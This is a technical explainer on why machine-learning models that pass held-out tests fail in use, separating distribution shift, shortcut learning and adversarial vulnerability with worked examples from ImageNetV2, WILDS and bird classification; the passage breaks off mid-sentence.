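# Distribution shift, shortcut learning and adversarial vulnerability as separate reasons models fail

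## How a model can pass its test and fail in use

A machine-learning model can answer almost every test question correctly and still make frequent mistakes in use. Researchers have three main explanations for such failures. In a distribution shift, the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. In shortcut learning, the model has learned an unintended rule that happens to work on both the training data and the test. Adversarial vulnerability means that someone can, by searching, find a small change to an input that makes the model err. Writers often discuss all three under the word "robustness" and then treat evidence about one kind of failure as evidence about another. Telling them apart requires knowing what a test result guarantees, which depends on how engineers train and test the model.

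### Training and the held-out test

Much of the research concerns classification, the task of sorting inputs into categories. For a spam filter, the input is an email and the label is the correct answer, "spam" or "not spam". A feature is any property of the input that might help predict the label, such as a word in the subject line or the number of links. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) defines a classifier as a mapping from inputs to labels. The mapping that a trained model carries out is its decision rule, a term that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applies to any machine-learning model. A model has a decision rule even if nobody has written it down, and nobody could write down the rule of a large model.

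The filter's builders start with a collection of emails with known labels and choose a loss function, which gives each answer a number that is higher the worse the answer. The simplest loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Training looks for the settings that make the average loss over the collection as small as possible. In a neural network these settings are the parameters, often many millions of numbers, which start at random values. Many times over, the network labels some examples, the loss function scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. (The loss during training is usually a smooth one that also takes the model's confidence into account, because a tiny change to a parameter rarely changes the number of errors.) Theorists call this method empirical risk minimisation, and *Mathematical theory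 of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning as empirical risk minimisation over sets of neural networks.

This training procedure does not use information about why a label is correct. It favours any feature that lowers the average loss, whether or not the designers want the model to rely on it.

A low average loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on anything else. A table that stores every training email next to its label makes no mistakes on the training set but cannot classify a new message. Engineers therefore shuffle the examples, train on one part and test on the other. Because the split is random, the two parts differ only by chance, and the held-out part works as an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, which uses new examples from the same distribution as the training data. A benchmark is a public, standardised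 version of this arrangement. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its components as a learning problem, a fixed split of the data, a metric and a leaderboard.

### What a test score certifies

The distribution, usually written $P$, consists of the probabilities with which inputs and their correct labels occur in some setting, for instance in the mail that reaches one company. The standard theory makes no assumption about what $P$ looks like, and the learner never sees it directly, only examples from it. The expected error of a decision rule $f$ is its average loss over examples drawn from $P$:

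$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss. With the 0-or-1 loss, $R_P(f)$ is the probability that the model gets a new example drawn from $P$ wrong, and expected accuracy is $1 - R_P(f)$.

Even the best possible rule may have an expected error above zero. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's gender from height alone. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, then any rule errs on at least 40% of them. Human labellers also make mistakes, which raises this minimum error.

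Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute $R_P(f)$, and the test score serves as an estimate of it. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is reliable if the test examples had no influence on the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough. The average test loss is then close to the expected error by the law of large numbers.

A metric from a finite test set is random, as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) puts it, because another draw of test examples would have given another value. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation, and for an accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent examples it is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. A model that labels 95% of 10,000 images correctly has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends computing the usual 95%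 confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives about 94.6% to 95.4%. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) use a different method and get an interval of similar width, 95.5% to 96.3%, for an image classifier that scored 95.9%. They note that with 10,000 examples the interval extends at most about one percentage point either way, whatever the accuracy.

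Smaller tests are much less precise. On 100 images the same formula gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the formula is doubtful at that size. A model that answers all of 50 questions correctly would get a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its accuracy is known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of examples but advise against it below a few hundred.

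The data may also not be a random sample from a well-defined population. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of drug discovery, where chemists choose by hand which compounds to test in the laboratory, and therefore which ones have known labels. In language-model testing, it can be hard to say what population the questions come from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. This makes the statistics workable, but the population is hypothetical, and related questions, such as several about one passage of text, are not independent draws from it.

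A model can also pass its test because researchers have reused the test set. Statistical theory calls for keeping the test set locked away, but *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, observes that researchers put it on the internet and tuned model after model against it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates the danger with $k$ rules that guess labels at random between two classes. If only the rules that score better than half on the $n$ test examples get to vote, their combined vote beats chance on the test set by a margin of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ but is still no better than chance on new data.

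A drop in accuracy between an old test and a new one can therefore have several sources, and Recht and colleagues separate them with a simple identity. Write $L_S$ for the model's error on the old test $S$, drawn from $P$, and $L_{S'}$ for its error on a new test $S'$, drawn from a possibly different distribution $Q$. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - R_P) + (R_P - R_Q) + (R_Q - L_{S'})$$

The term $L_S - R_P$ measures how much tuning against the old test has made the model look better than it is, plus ordinary sampling error. The term $R_Q - L_{S'}$ is sampling error in the new test. Only $R_P - R_Q$ reflects a difference between the distributions. Overuse of a test and sampling error are not distribution shift, although either can make a model do worse on new data than on the old test.

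Even a large, fresh and properly sampled test shows only how well the model would do on average over further draws from $P$. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that any broader conclusion needs further assumptions, even the conclusion that the model would do equally well on a similar benchmark.

### What users assume without saying so

People who deploy a model because it scored well on a test usually want to conclude that it will also work in use. That conclusion requires three more assumptions, which they mostly make without noticing. They assume that the data distribution $P$ will stay the same, that a high score means the model learned the intended rule, and that nobody is choosing inputs to cause errors. Distribution shift violates the first assumption, shortcut learning the second, and adversarial attacks the third.

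The standard theory assumes that $P$ is constant. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain that it has no "time" parameter, so the distribution cannot change between training and use. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a description of the i.i.d. assumption as "the big lie in machine learning". In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) trace the habit of shuffling data into training and test sets to the same belief in a static relationship between inputs and outcomes. A random split keeps that relationship the same across the two sets, but it cannot ensure that the relationship holds for data outside the collection.

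When the assumption breaks, the result is a distribution shift. Suppose the spam filter misclassifies 2% of English messages and 32% of messages in other languages. If 90% of the test mail is English, its expected error on that mail is 5%. At a firm where half the mail is in other languages, its expected error is 17%. Only the mix of languages differs, since the decision rule and the error rate within each group are the same. The 5% figure was correct for $P$, but it doesn't apply to the firm's mail, which comes from $Q$.

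A model can score highly on its test without having learned the rule its designers intended. Suppose the builders of a spam filter took their spam from one archive whose server adds a short line at the foot of every message, and took their ordinary mail from other places. A filter that looks only for that line will make almost no errors in training or on the held-out emails, since the random split put the line into both parts. The line is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but the designers do not want the filter to use it. The filter's rule is a shortcut, as is an image classifier's rule of recognising cows by the grass around them.

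The i.i.d. test cannot expose such a rule. If two decision rules give different answers on a fraction $\delta$ of the examples from $P$, their expected errors under the 0-or-1 loss differ by at most $\delta$. For example, if a rule based on the message and a rule based on the footer disagree on one email in a thousand, their expected scores differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Even a perfectly precise measurement of that gap would not show which rule was intended, because neither $P$ nor the loss specifies the designers' intention. People supply it themselves, helped by what Geirhos and colleagues describe as a tacit assumption that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. Hullman and colleagues accordingly attribute the fault to a mismatch between the properties people expect to matter and the ones that drive the model's predictions, rather than to a failure of learning.

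A spam filter can also fail because spammers adapt to it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Adversarial Classification* that "essentially all data mining algorithms" assume that the process generating the data is independent of what the data miner does. Spammers violate this assumption. Once filters had learned which words marked spam, spammers began to insert innocent words and to break up the telltale ones with punctuation. A change of this kind to an input is called a perturbation. In research on images, it is often an adjustment of pixel values that is too slight for a person to notice but changes the label the model assigns.

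Spam can be described as a cause of distribution shift, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) presents an attack as a deliberate violation of the assumption that training and test data share a distribution. Dalvi and colleagues give a reason for treating spam separately from other shifts. Methods for coping with drift allow the data to change over time, but not in a way that depends on the classifier. Spammers adapt their messages to the filter in use, so replacing the filter changes which messages get through.

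An attacker can also break the assumption that examples are independent. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that someone who has found one input the model gets wrong can send it repeatedly. A spam filter with an expected error of 5% will then fail on every copy of that message, even though 5% remains a good estimate of its error on ordinary mail.

A good test score gives little warning of adversarial vulnerability. As a possible explanation, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, suggested that the damaging inputs are so improbable that a test set contains few or none of them, even though one lies close to practically every test image. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur. Whatever their frequency, an attacker can search for them instead of drawing inputs at random, so security against attack needs a different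 measure. According to *A Research Agenda* (2019), the usual measure averages over starting inputs from the ordinary distribution but takes the worst case over the permitted perturbations of each. A model can do well on the plain average and badly on this measure, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the observation that ordinary training often produces such models.

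A distribution shift is a difference between two distributions, a shortcut is a property of the learned rule, and adversarial vulnerability is a property of how that rule behaves near given inputs when someone searches for errors. One can establish a shift by comparing two bodies of mail, without a filter. The footer rule is a shortcut from the day training ends, even if every future message comes from the same $P$ and the rule never causes a visible error.

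A single incident can still involve more than one of these problems. If the archive's server stops adding its footer, the distribution has shifted, and the filter lets spam through because its rule was a shortcut. If a spammer discovers that the filter relies on the footer and deletes it on purpose, the filter fails because of the same shortcut, but this time someone had searched for the weakness. Retraining the filter on new mail from the server might repair it in the first case, but in the second the spammer would look for whatever the retrained filter relies on.

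## Distribution shift: when the data change

The distribution $P$ of a model's training data and the distribution $Q$ of the data it receives in use are both joint distributions over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. Any joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

For email, $P(x)$ is the frequency of each message, and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a message with that text is spam. In the other product, $P(y)P(x\mid y)$, the first factor is the overall share of spam, and the second is how often each message appears within spam or within ordinary mail. The main kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

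### Kinds of shift

Under the 0-1 loss, the best possible rule gives each input its most probable label. That rule depends only on $P(y\mid x)$, so the best rule for the old data is also best for the new data unless the shift changes the most probable label for some inputs.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Medical scanners are a common case. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) mentions the magnetic field strength of MRI machines and the radiation dose in CT, both of which alter how images look. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the images change, but a given image still indicates the same disease. The rule that was best on the old data therefore remains the best on every kind of image those data contained. Its error may still rise if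 the new inputs are more ambiguous, just as a rule that guesses gender from height does worse in a group where everyone is 1.70 metres tall. A trained model's error can rise much more than the best rule's, because the model has learned little about inputs that were rare in the training data and nothing directly about inputs that were absent from it.

In a label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. This happens when a disease becomes rarer but affects patients in the same way as before. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 90% of sick people, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of healthy people. If a fraction $\pi$ of the people tested are sick, its accuracy is $0.9\pi + 0.9(1-\pi) = 0.9$ whatever the value of $\pi$. The share of positive results that are true is

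$$P(\text{sick}\mid\text{positive}) = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

When half of 10,000 people are sick, the test gives 4,500 true positives and 500 false ones, so 90% of the positives are true. When 1% are sick, it gives 90 true positives and 990 false ones, so only about 8% are true. The test's accuracy is 90% in both cases.

The best rule has also changed. At 1% prevalence, a person with a positive result is still about 92% likely to be healthy, so a rule that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate, which is better than the test. (A clinic would not adopt this rule, because missing a sick patient does more harm than a false alarm, and the 0-or-1 loss counts both errors equally.) An engineer who knows the new prevalence can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it, since under a label shift $Q(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(y\mid x)\,Q(y)/P(y)$. The correction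 requires the model's original probabilities to be accurate. A label shift does not always change the best rule, since a perfect test would stay perfect at any prevalence if sick and healthy people never produced the same result.

In a concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers a model trained to predict income from Californian survey records and then applied to Puerto Rico. Two people with the same recorded schooling and occupation can have different chances of a high income in the two places. Wherever the more probable answer differs, the best rule for California gives the less probable answer in Puerto Rico, and more Californian data would only reinforce that answer. A smaller change can leave the best rule the same but still raise its error. If the probability of the most likely label drops from 90% to 70%, the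 rule errs on 30% of such cases instead of 10%.

Subpopulation shift can fall under more than one of these definitions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) describes the data as a mixture of groups, each with its own distribution $P_d$, so that $P = \sum_d q_d P_d$. Every group in the new data also occurs in the training data, but the shares $q_d$ change. This happens when the spam filter is used at a firm with more foreign-language mail, or when a filter for toxic online comments moves to a forum where people discuss a particular religion more often. If the input reveals the group, as the language of an email does, and nothing changes within the groups, the rule that was best for the old data is still best for the new data. The best rule may change if the input doesn't reveal the group. For example, the same sales message may be spam to private users but ordinary mail to a marketing department.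 If marketing staff go from 10% of the recipients to 90%, the best label for that message changes from spam to ordinary mail.

Real shifts usually change several factors at once. A new hospital, for example, may have different machines, patients and disease prevalence. Terminology also varies, and Su and colleagues use "distribution shift" to mean only covariate shift.

A shift does not always lower accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines prior-data fitted networks, which train on many artificial tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training. As inputs move far from the table's known examples, the model's answer approaches a single constant label, and its accuracy approaches the share of new cases with that label. In a census dataset where the model predicts high or low income, a shift towards women leaves accuracy the same or higher even though the model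 has stopped using its input, because fewer women in the data have high incomes and "low income" is more often right. In a dataset on forest types, a shift towards higher ground lowers accuracy because the constant label matches few of the trees there.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a rule learned in one setting will work in another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then serves a new user. For problems with two labels, they showed that a rule's error on the new distribution is at most the sum of three quantities, namely its error on the old distribution, a measure of the divergence between the two sets of inputs, and the combined error of the best single rule for both settings:

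$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules the learner can choose from and $h$ is any rule in it. Two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ may disagree more often on old inputs than on new ones, or the reverse. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates of disagreement over all pairs of rules. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $R_P(h') + R_Q(h')$ over all rules $h'$ in $\mathcal{H}$. When researchers estimate the divergence from samples, the bound includes a further term for sampling error.

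To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint rule. On the new data, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. By the definition of the divergence, that disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher than on the old data. On the old data, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of the errors of $h^*$ on the old and new data. For example, a filter that errs on 2% of old mail, with $\tfrac{1}{2}d = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.03$, errs on at most 10% of new mail.

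The divergence term is useful because estimating it takes no labels from the new setting. One trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the better it succeeds, the larger the divergence. (Finding the best such classifier is usually computationally intractable, so in practice researchers approximate it.)

However, measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from the new setting, and without them a user has to assume that it is small. Suppose the inputs keep the same distribution but every label reverses. The divergence is then zero, and a rule with no errors on the old data is wrong every time on the new data. The bound still holds, because any rule's two errors now add up to 1 and so $\lambda = 1$, but it only limits the error to at most 100%. A small divergence is therefore no evidence against concept shift. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their result is relative to the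 best joint rule, and that an absolute guarantee would need stronger assumptions about how the two settings are related.

A large bound does not mean the model will fail. If $\mathcal{H}$ is very flexible, it may contain two rules that agree on all the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound is uninformative even if the model works well. The bound also applies to average error on one new distribution, so it does not limit the error on a small group within that distribution.

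### Natural and synthetic shifts

Theory cannot determine how much harm shifts do in practice, and experimental results depend on where the changed data come from. In a synthetic shift, researchers edit the inputs, for example by adding noise to photographs or pasting birds onto new backgrounds. In a natural shift, the data are unedited but differ because of how they were collected, as with photographs from another camera or records from another hospital.

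Synthetic shifts allow controlled experiments, because the researcher knows exactly what changed, but robustness to them is weak evidence of robustness to natural shifts. Some results do carry over, and Koh and colleagues cite a finding that training on artificially blurred images improves performance on naturally blurry photographs. They also cite evidence, including a comparison of 204 ImageNet models by Taori and colleagues, that a model can withstand artificial corruption and still do badly on a new dataset. One method that helped on a standard image dataset consistently made models less robust on real satellite images.

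### The ImageNet replication

Recht and colleagues tested models under about the mildest natural shift possible by repeating the original data collection for ImageNet, a large set of web photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet's creators had collected candidate photographs from sites such as Flickr and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed the named object. Recht and colleagues collected Flickr photographs from a similar period and gave workers nearly the same task. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who picked it for its category was its selection frequency. The team also measured this frequency for some of the original test photographs, then drew ten new photographs per category with matching frequencies and removed incorrect images by hand. The resulting 10,000 photographs form the main version of ImageNetV2.

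Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test. The best model on the original test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues equate the loss to about five years of progress in the field. Sampling error could explain only about one point of it. Tuning against the original test was also an unlikely cause, since later models had more opportunity for it but lost no more accuracy than earlier ones. The leading explanation was therefore a difference between the distributions of the two tests.

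They then showed how sensitive the result was to the choice of photographs by building two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, both with higher selection frequencies.

| How the team chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
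| Most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The original test photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements. By this measure, the matched set should have been slightly easier than the original, so the 11.8-point drop on it was hard to explain.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of a photograph's true selection frequency. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two groups have identical records, but the fair coins will land heads only half the time when flipped again. Similarly, the Flickr pool contained many photographs that few workers would normally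 pick, so a high measured frequency for one of its photographs was often due to luck. An original ImageNet photograph with the same measurement came from a collection that workers had already filtered, so its true frequency was probably higher.

Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurement with 40 workers per photograph. The original photographs now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was in fact harder. Both figures were higher than before, which the team attributes to changes such as screening the workers. They also repeated the matching on the original data using five workers' answers per photograph instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts. After correcting for the noise, they estimated that only $3.6 \pm 1.5$ points of an average drop of $11.7 \pm 1.0$ remained unexplained.

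The size of the remaining drop depends on the statistical method, and two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that some of it may come from variation among the workers, since some select photographs more readily than others whatever the photographs show, and they do not rule out tuning against the old test. Their reply undermines the more alarming reading, that models lose 12 points when researchers faithfully repeat the data collection, because the new test was harder than the old one in a way that people could measure. It does not show that the models are robust, since both teams found that accuracy falls on photographs that fewer people select.

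Labels are a further complication. Many photographs show several objects, but the standard score accepts only one answer. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) finds that such photographs are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original ImageNet and attributes a substantial part of the drop to them. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) corrected the original test labels and found that accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained models and by 5–6% for language models that accept images.

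The gap remains in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), where 36 models average 79% on the original test and 72% on ImageNetV2. The study also tested them on the hardest ImageNetV2 photographs, defined as those that at least 50 of a separate group of 66 classifiers got wrong. The 36 models scored only 23% on these, but 49% of their errors were on photographs with wrong labels. On the hard photographs whose labels the researchers had verified, they scored 45%. A difference in accuracy between two test sets can therefore reflect differences in label quality as well as in the photographs.

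### Shifts in real applications

ImageNetV2 was meant to avoid a shift. WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, collects ten datasets with large shifts that arise in real applications. In some, the new data come from places or sources absent from training, and in others the score is the model's result on its worst group. The table gives six of the results for ordinary training.

| Task | Change | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
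|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in wildlife photographs | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in field photographs | New places and times | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of average | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
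| Completing computer code | New code repositories | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 |

(Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each category and averages over categories, so rare animals count as much as common ones.)

Such a drop may occur partly because the new data are harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for instance, which makes the heads harder to pick out whatever data the model was trained on. For wheat and land use, Koh and colleagues therefore tested the ordinary model on the new setting alongside one whose training data included examples from that setting. The tumour comparison lacks this control.

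The table does not measure how often shifts cause harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance. They also examined datasets where the shift made little difference, including driving scenes from different locations and restaurant and shop reviews by different users. In records of police stops in New York, a model that predicted whether a pedestrian carried a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and locations. Training specifically on the affected groups did not help, so the distribution shift was not the cause. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

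Wang and colleagues asked which kind of shift is most common in tabular data, meaning records with columns such as age, occupation and income. Their study, also known as WhyShift, now covers eight datasets and 172 pairs of old and new distributions. Changes in $P(y\mid x)$ were the most common, although machine-learning research has concentrated on covariate shift. An earlier version attributed most of the performance drop to a changed $P(y\mid x)$ in either 80% or 87% of 169 pairs with large drops (it reports both figures). Methods designed to withstand shifts did no better overall than ordinary ones, and the type of model and the tuning mattered more.

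*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) explains that people label pictures consistently, so the change in image data seems to be mostly in the inputs. Tables, by contrast, often lack variables that affect the outcome. If local wage levels are not among the columns, moving to a place with lower wages changes the probability of a high income for people with identical records. A missing column can thus produce a concept shift, and adding it may turn the shift into a covariate shift.

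*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* found that, across 15 tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare, the loss of performance was strongly related to changes in the label distribution $P(y)$. This result appears to differ from the previous one, but the two are compatible because a change in $P(y\mid x)$ usually changes the overall frequency of each label too. The correlation with $P(y)$ therefore does not establish label shift in the strict sense, which requires $P(x\mid y)$ to stay fixed.

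### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine models pretrained on many tables and found that the relationship between performance on the original and shifted distributions known from classical tabular models also holds for them. Small average losses can hide large ones for particular groups. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the model TabPFN scored 79.6 on average when its training and test data came from the same place and 78.2 when they came from different places. Its score on the worst group was 66.8 even when the data came from the same place. An adaptation aimed at weak groups raised that score to 77.2 and left the average almost unchanged.

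Progress on WILDS has been uneven. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports a training method that raised average accuracy on the tumour task from 88.7% to 96.7%, but the score on wildlife photographs only from 31.3 to 32.7. The starting tumour accuracy is far above the 70.3% of Koh and colleagues, so differences in set-up can matter more than a new method. Earlier research had a similar problem. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), when the DomainBed benchmark put 14 training methods through the same tests, most of their claimed gains turned out to come from inconsistent evaluation.

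How much performance drops also depends on what changes in the data. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested models that predict how physical systems such as waves evolve. Errors grew most when the scale of the dynamics changed, alone or together with other conditions. When only the starting state differed from training, errors often stayed close to their usual level, and some fell.

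When a model has been trained on much of the web, it may be unclear whether a test involves a distribution shift. CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, scores highly on the standard benchmarks of photographs, drawings and cartoons without being trained specifically on them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that CLIP may already have been trained on these test images or similar ones. It also finds that the image styles within each benchmark are not well separated, so it tests CLIP on a wider range of datasets instead.

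## Shortcut learning: when the model learns an unintended rule

A model can learn a shortcut even if its data never change, because many rules can fit the same training examples and the designers usually want only one.

### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before. The first holds every possible rule, including useless ones. The second holds the rules that fit the training data. Some of these, such as a lookup table of training emails, overfit and fail on new examples from the same distribution. The third holds the rules that also pass the i.i.d. test, and the fourth holds only the intended rule. Shortcuts are rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail on out-of-distribution tests that the intended rule would pass.

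A small experiment illustrates the scheme. Each training image showed a star or a moon, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons always at the top left or bottom right. A rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel does not fit the training data, since both shapes contain white pixels. At least three rules pass the i.i.d. test. They use the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller than the stars. A simple three-layer network did very well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the answer, so it had learned the location rule.

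An out-of-distribution test can distinguish two rules only if they give different answers on it. Varying the size of the objects would expose a network that counts pixels, but a network that uses location would still pass.

Location was easy for the network in the experiment to use because the network was fully connected, which means that it had a separate weight for every pixel position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. To a person, the location rule may not seem simpler than the shape rule, because it requires combining the object's vertical position with its side of the image, and neither is informative alone.

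Animal researchers have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze, despite having poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Psychologists guard against such mistakes with Morgan's Canon, the rule that behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental ability when a simpler process would account for it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution when a model scores well on a test of "reasoning" or "object recognition".

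### A worked example

Suppose a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In both the training data and the i.i.d. test, 95% of photographs show either a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. A rule that uses only the background therefore scores 95%, while one that uses only the bird scores 90% because some birds are small or blurred. The bird rule's errors are equally common on both backgrounds.

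| Share of photographs where background and label agree | Accuracy of the background rule | Accuracy of the bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training data and i.i.d. test) | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

The background rule, which is the shortcut, scores highest on the i.i.d. test, and a larger test would only make that ranking more certain. It falls behind only when the background matches the label in fewer than 90% of photographs. When the background matches in only 5%, the same rule gets 95% of the photographs wrong.

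A model that uses both cues may be no more accurate than one that uses only the background. Suppose each cue indicates either "waterbird" or "landbird", the two kinds are equally common, and the cues err independently. The background is right 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1, and the odds for the bird cue are 9 to 1. When the cues disagree, the odds favor the background by 19 to 9, so the most accurate rule on this distribution is to follow the background every time. A model could do better by considering how clearly the bird is visible. If a clear view makes the bird cue 99% reliable, its odds of 99 to 1 outweigh the background's 19 to 1.

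Average accuracy also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The background rule is right on every photograph where background and label agree and wrong on all the others, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% even on the i.i.d. test. The bird rule scores 90% in both groups.

### Why training favours shortcuts

The network learns the shortcut in this example because the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the bird rule. Networks also learn shortcuts that predict the labels less well than the intended feature. According to Geirhos and colleagues, what a network learns most easily depends on its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method.

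Gradient descent tends to find simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias. If a network can lower its loss by using a patch of blue in the background, it may do so long before it learns to recognise beaks and feet, which takes several steps of processing. The star-and-moon experiment shows that what counts as simple depends on the network and may differ from what a person finds simple.

The loss function adds to the effect. For two classes, the usual loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive if the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The strength with which the example pushes the model's output towards the right answer is

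$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This equals 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at a margin of 3, and less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. Once the lake in the background has brought a picture of a duck to a margin of 3, the picture has only about a tenth of its original effect on teaching the network what a duck looks like. Pictures with the wrong background still have a large effect, but the network can memorise these few exceptions, so that it fits them in training and still fails on new ones.

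Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a mathematical account of why some features are easier to learn. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. It has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of outputs across the inputs that training can fit independently of each other, and each pattern's eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns it. In very wide networks the kernel stays almost constant during training. With a squared-error loss, the share of the error along pattern $i$ that remains after time $t$ is then

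$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the slower pattern still has 63% of its error when the faster one has only 1% left.

Lim and colleagues work out the eigenvalues for a linear network, which has no nonlinear steps, and data that form clusters. If the centres $\mu_k$ of the clusters are at right angles to each other, the pattern belonging to cluster $k$ has the eigenvalue

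$$\lambda_k = s + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $s$ is the average variance within clusters. In the bird example, waterbirds over water and landbirds over land each make up 47.5% of the data if the two kinds are equally common, while each mismatched cluster makes up 2.5%. If the centres are equally long, the network therefore learns the patterns of the large clusters first, and in those clusters the background agrees with the label.

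More training does not remove the imbalance. After training has converged, the size of the weight on each pattern is

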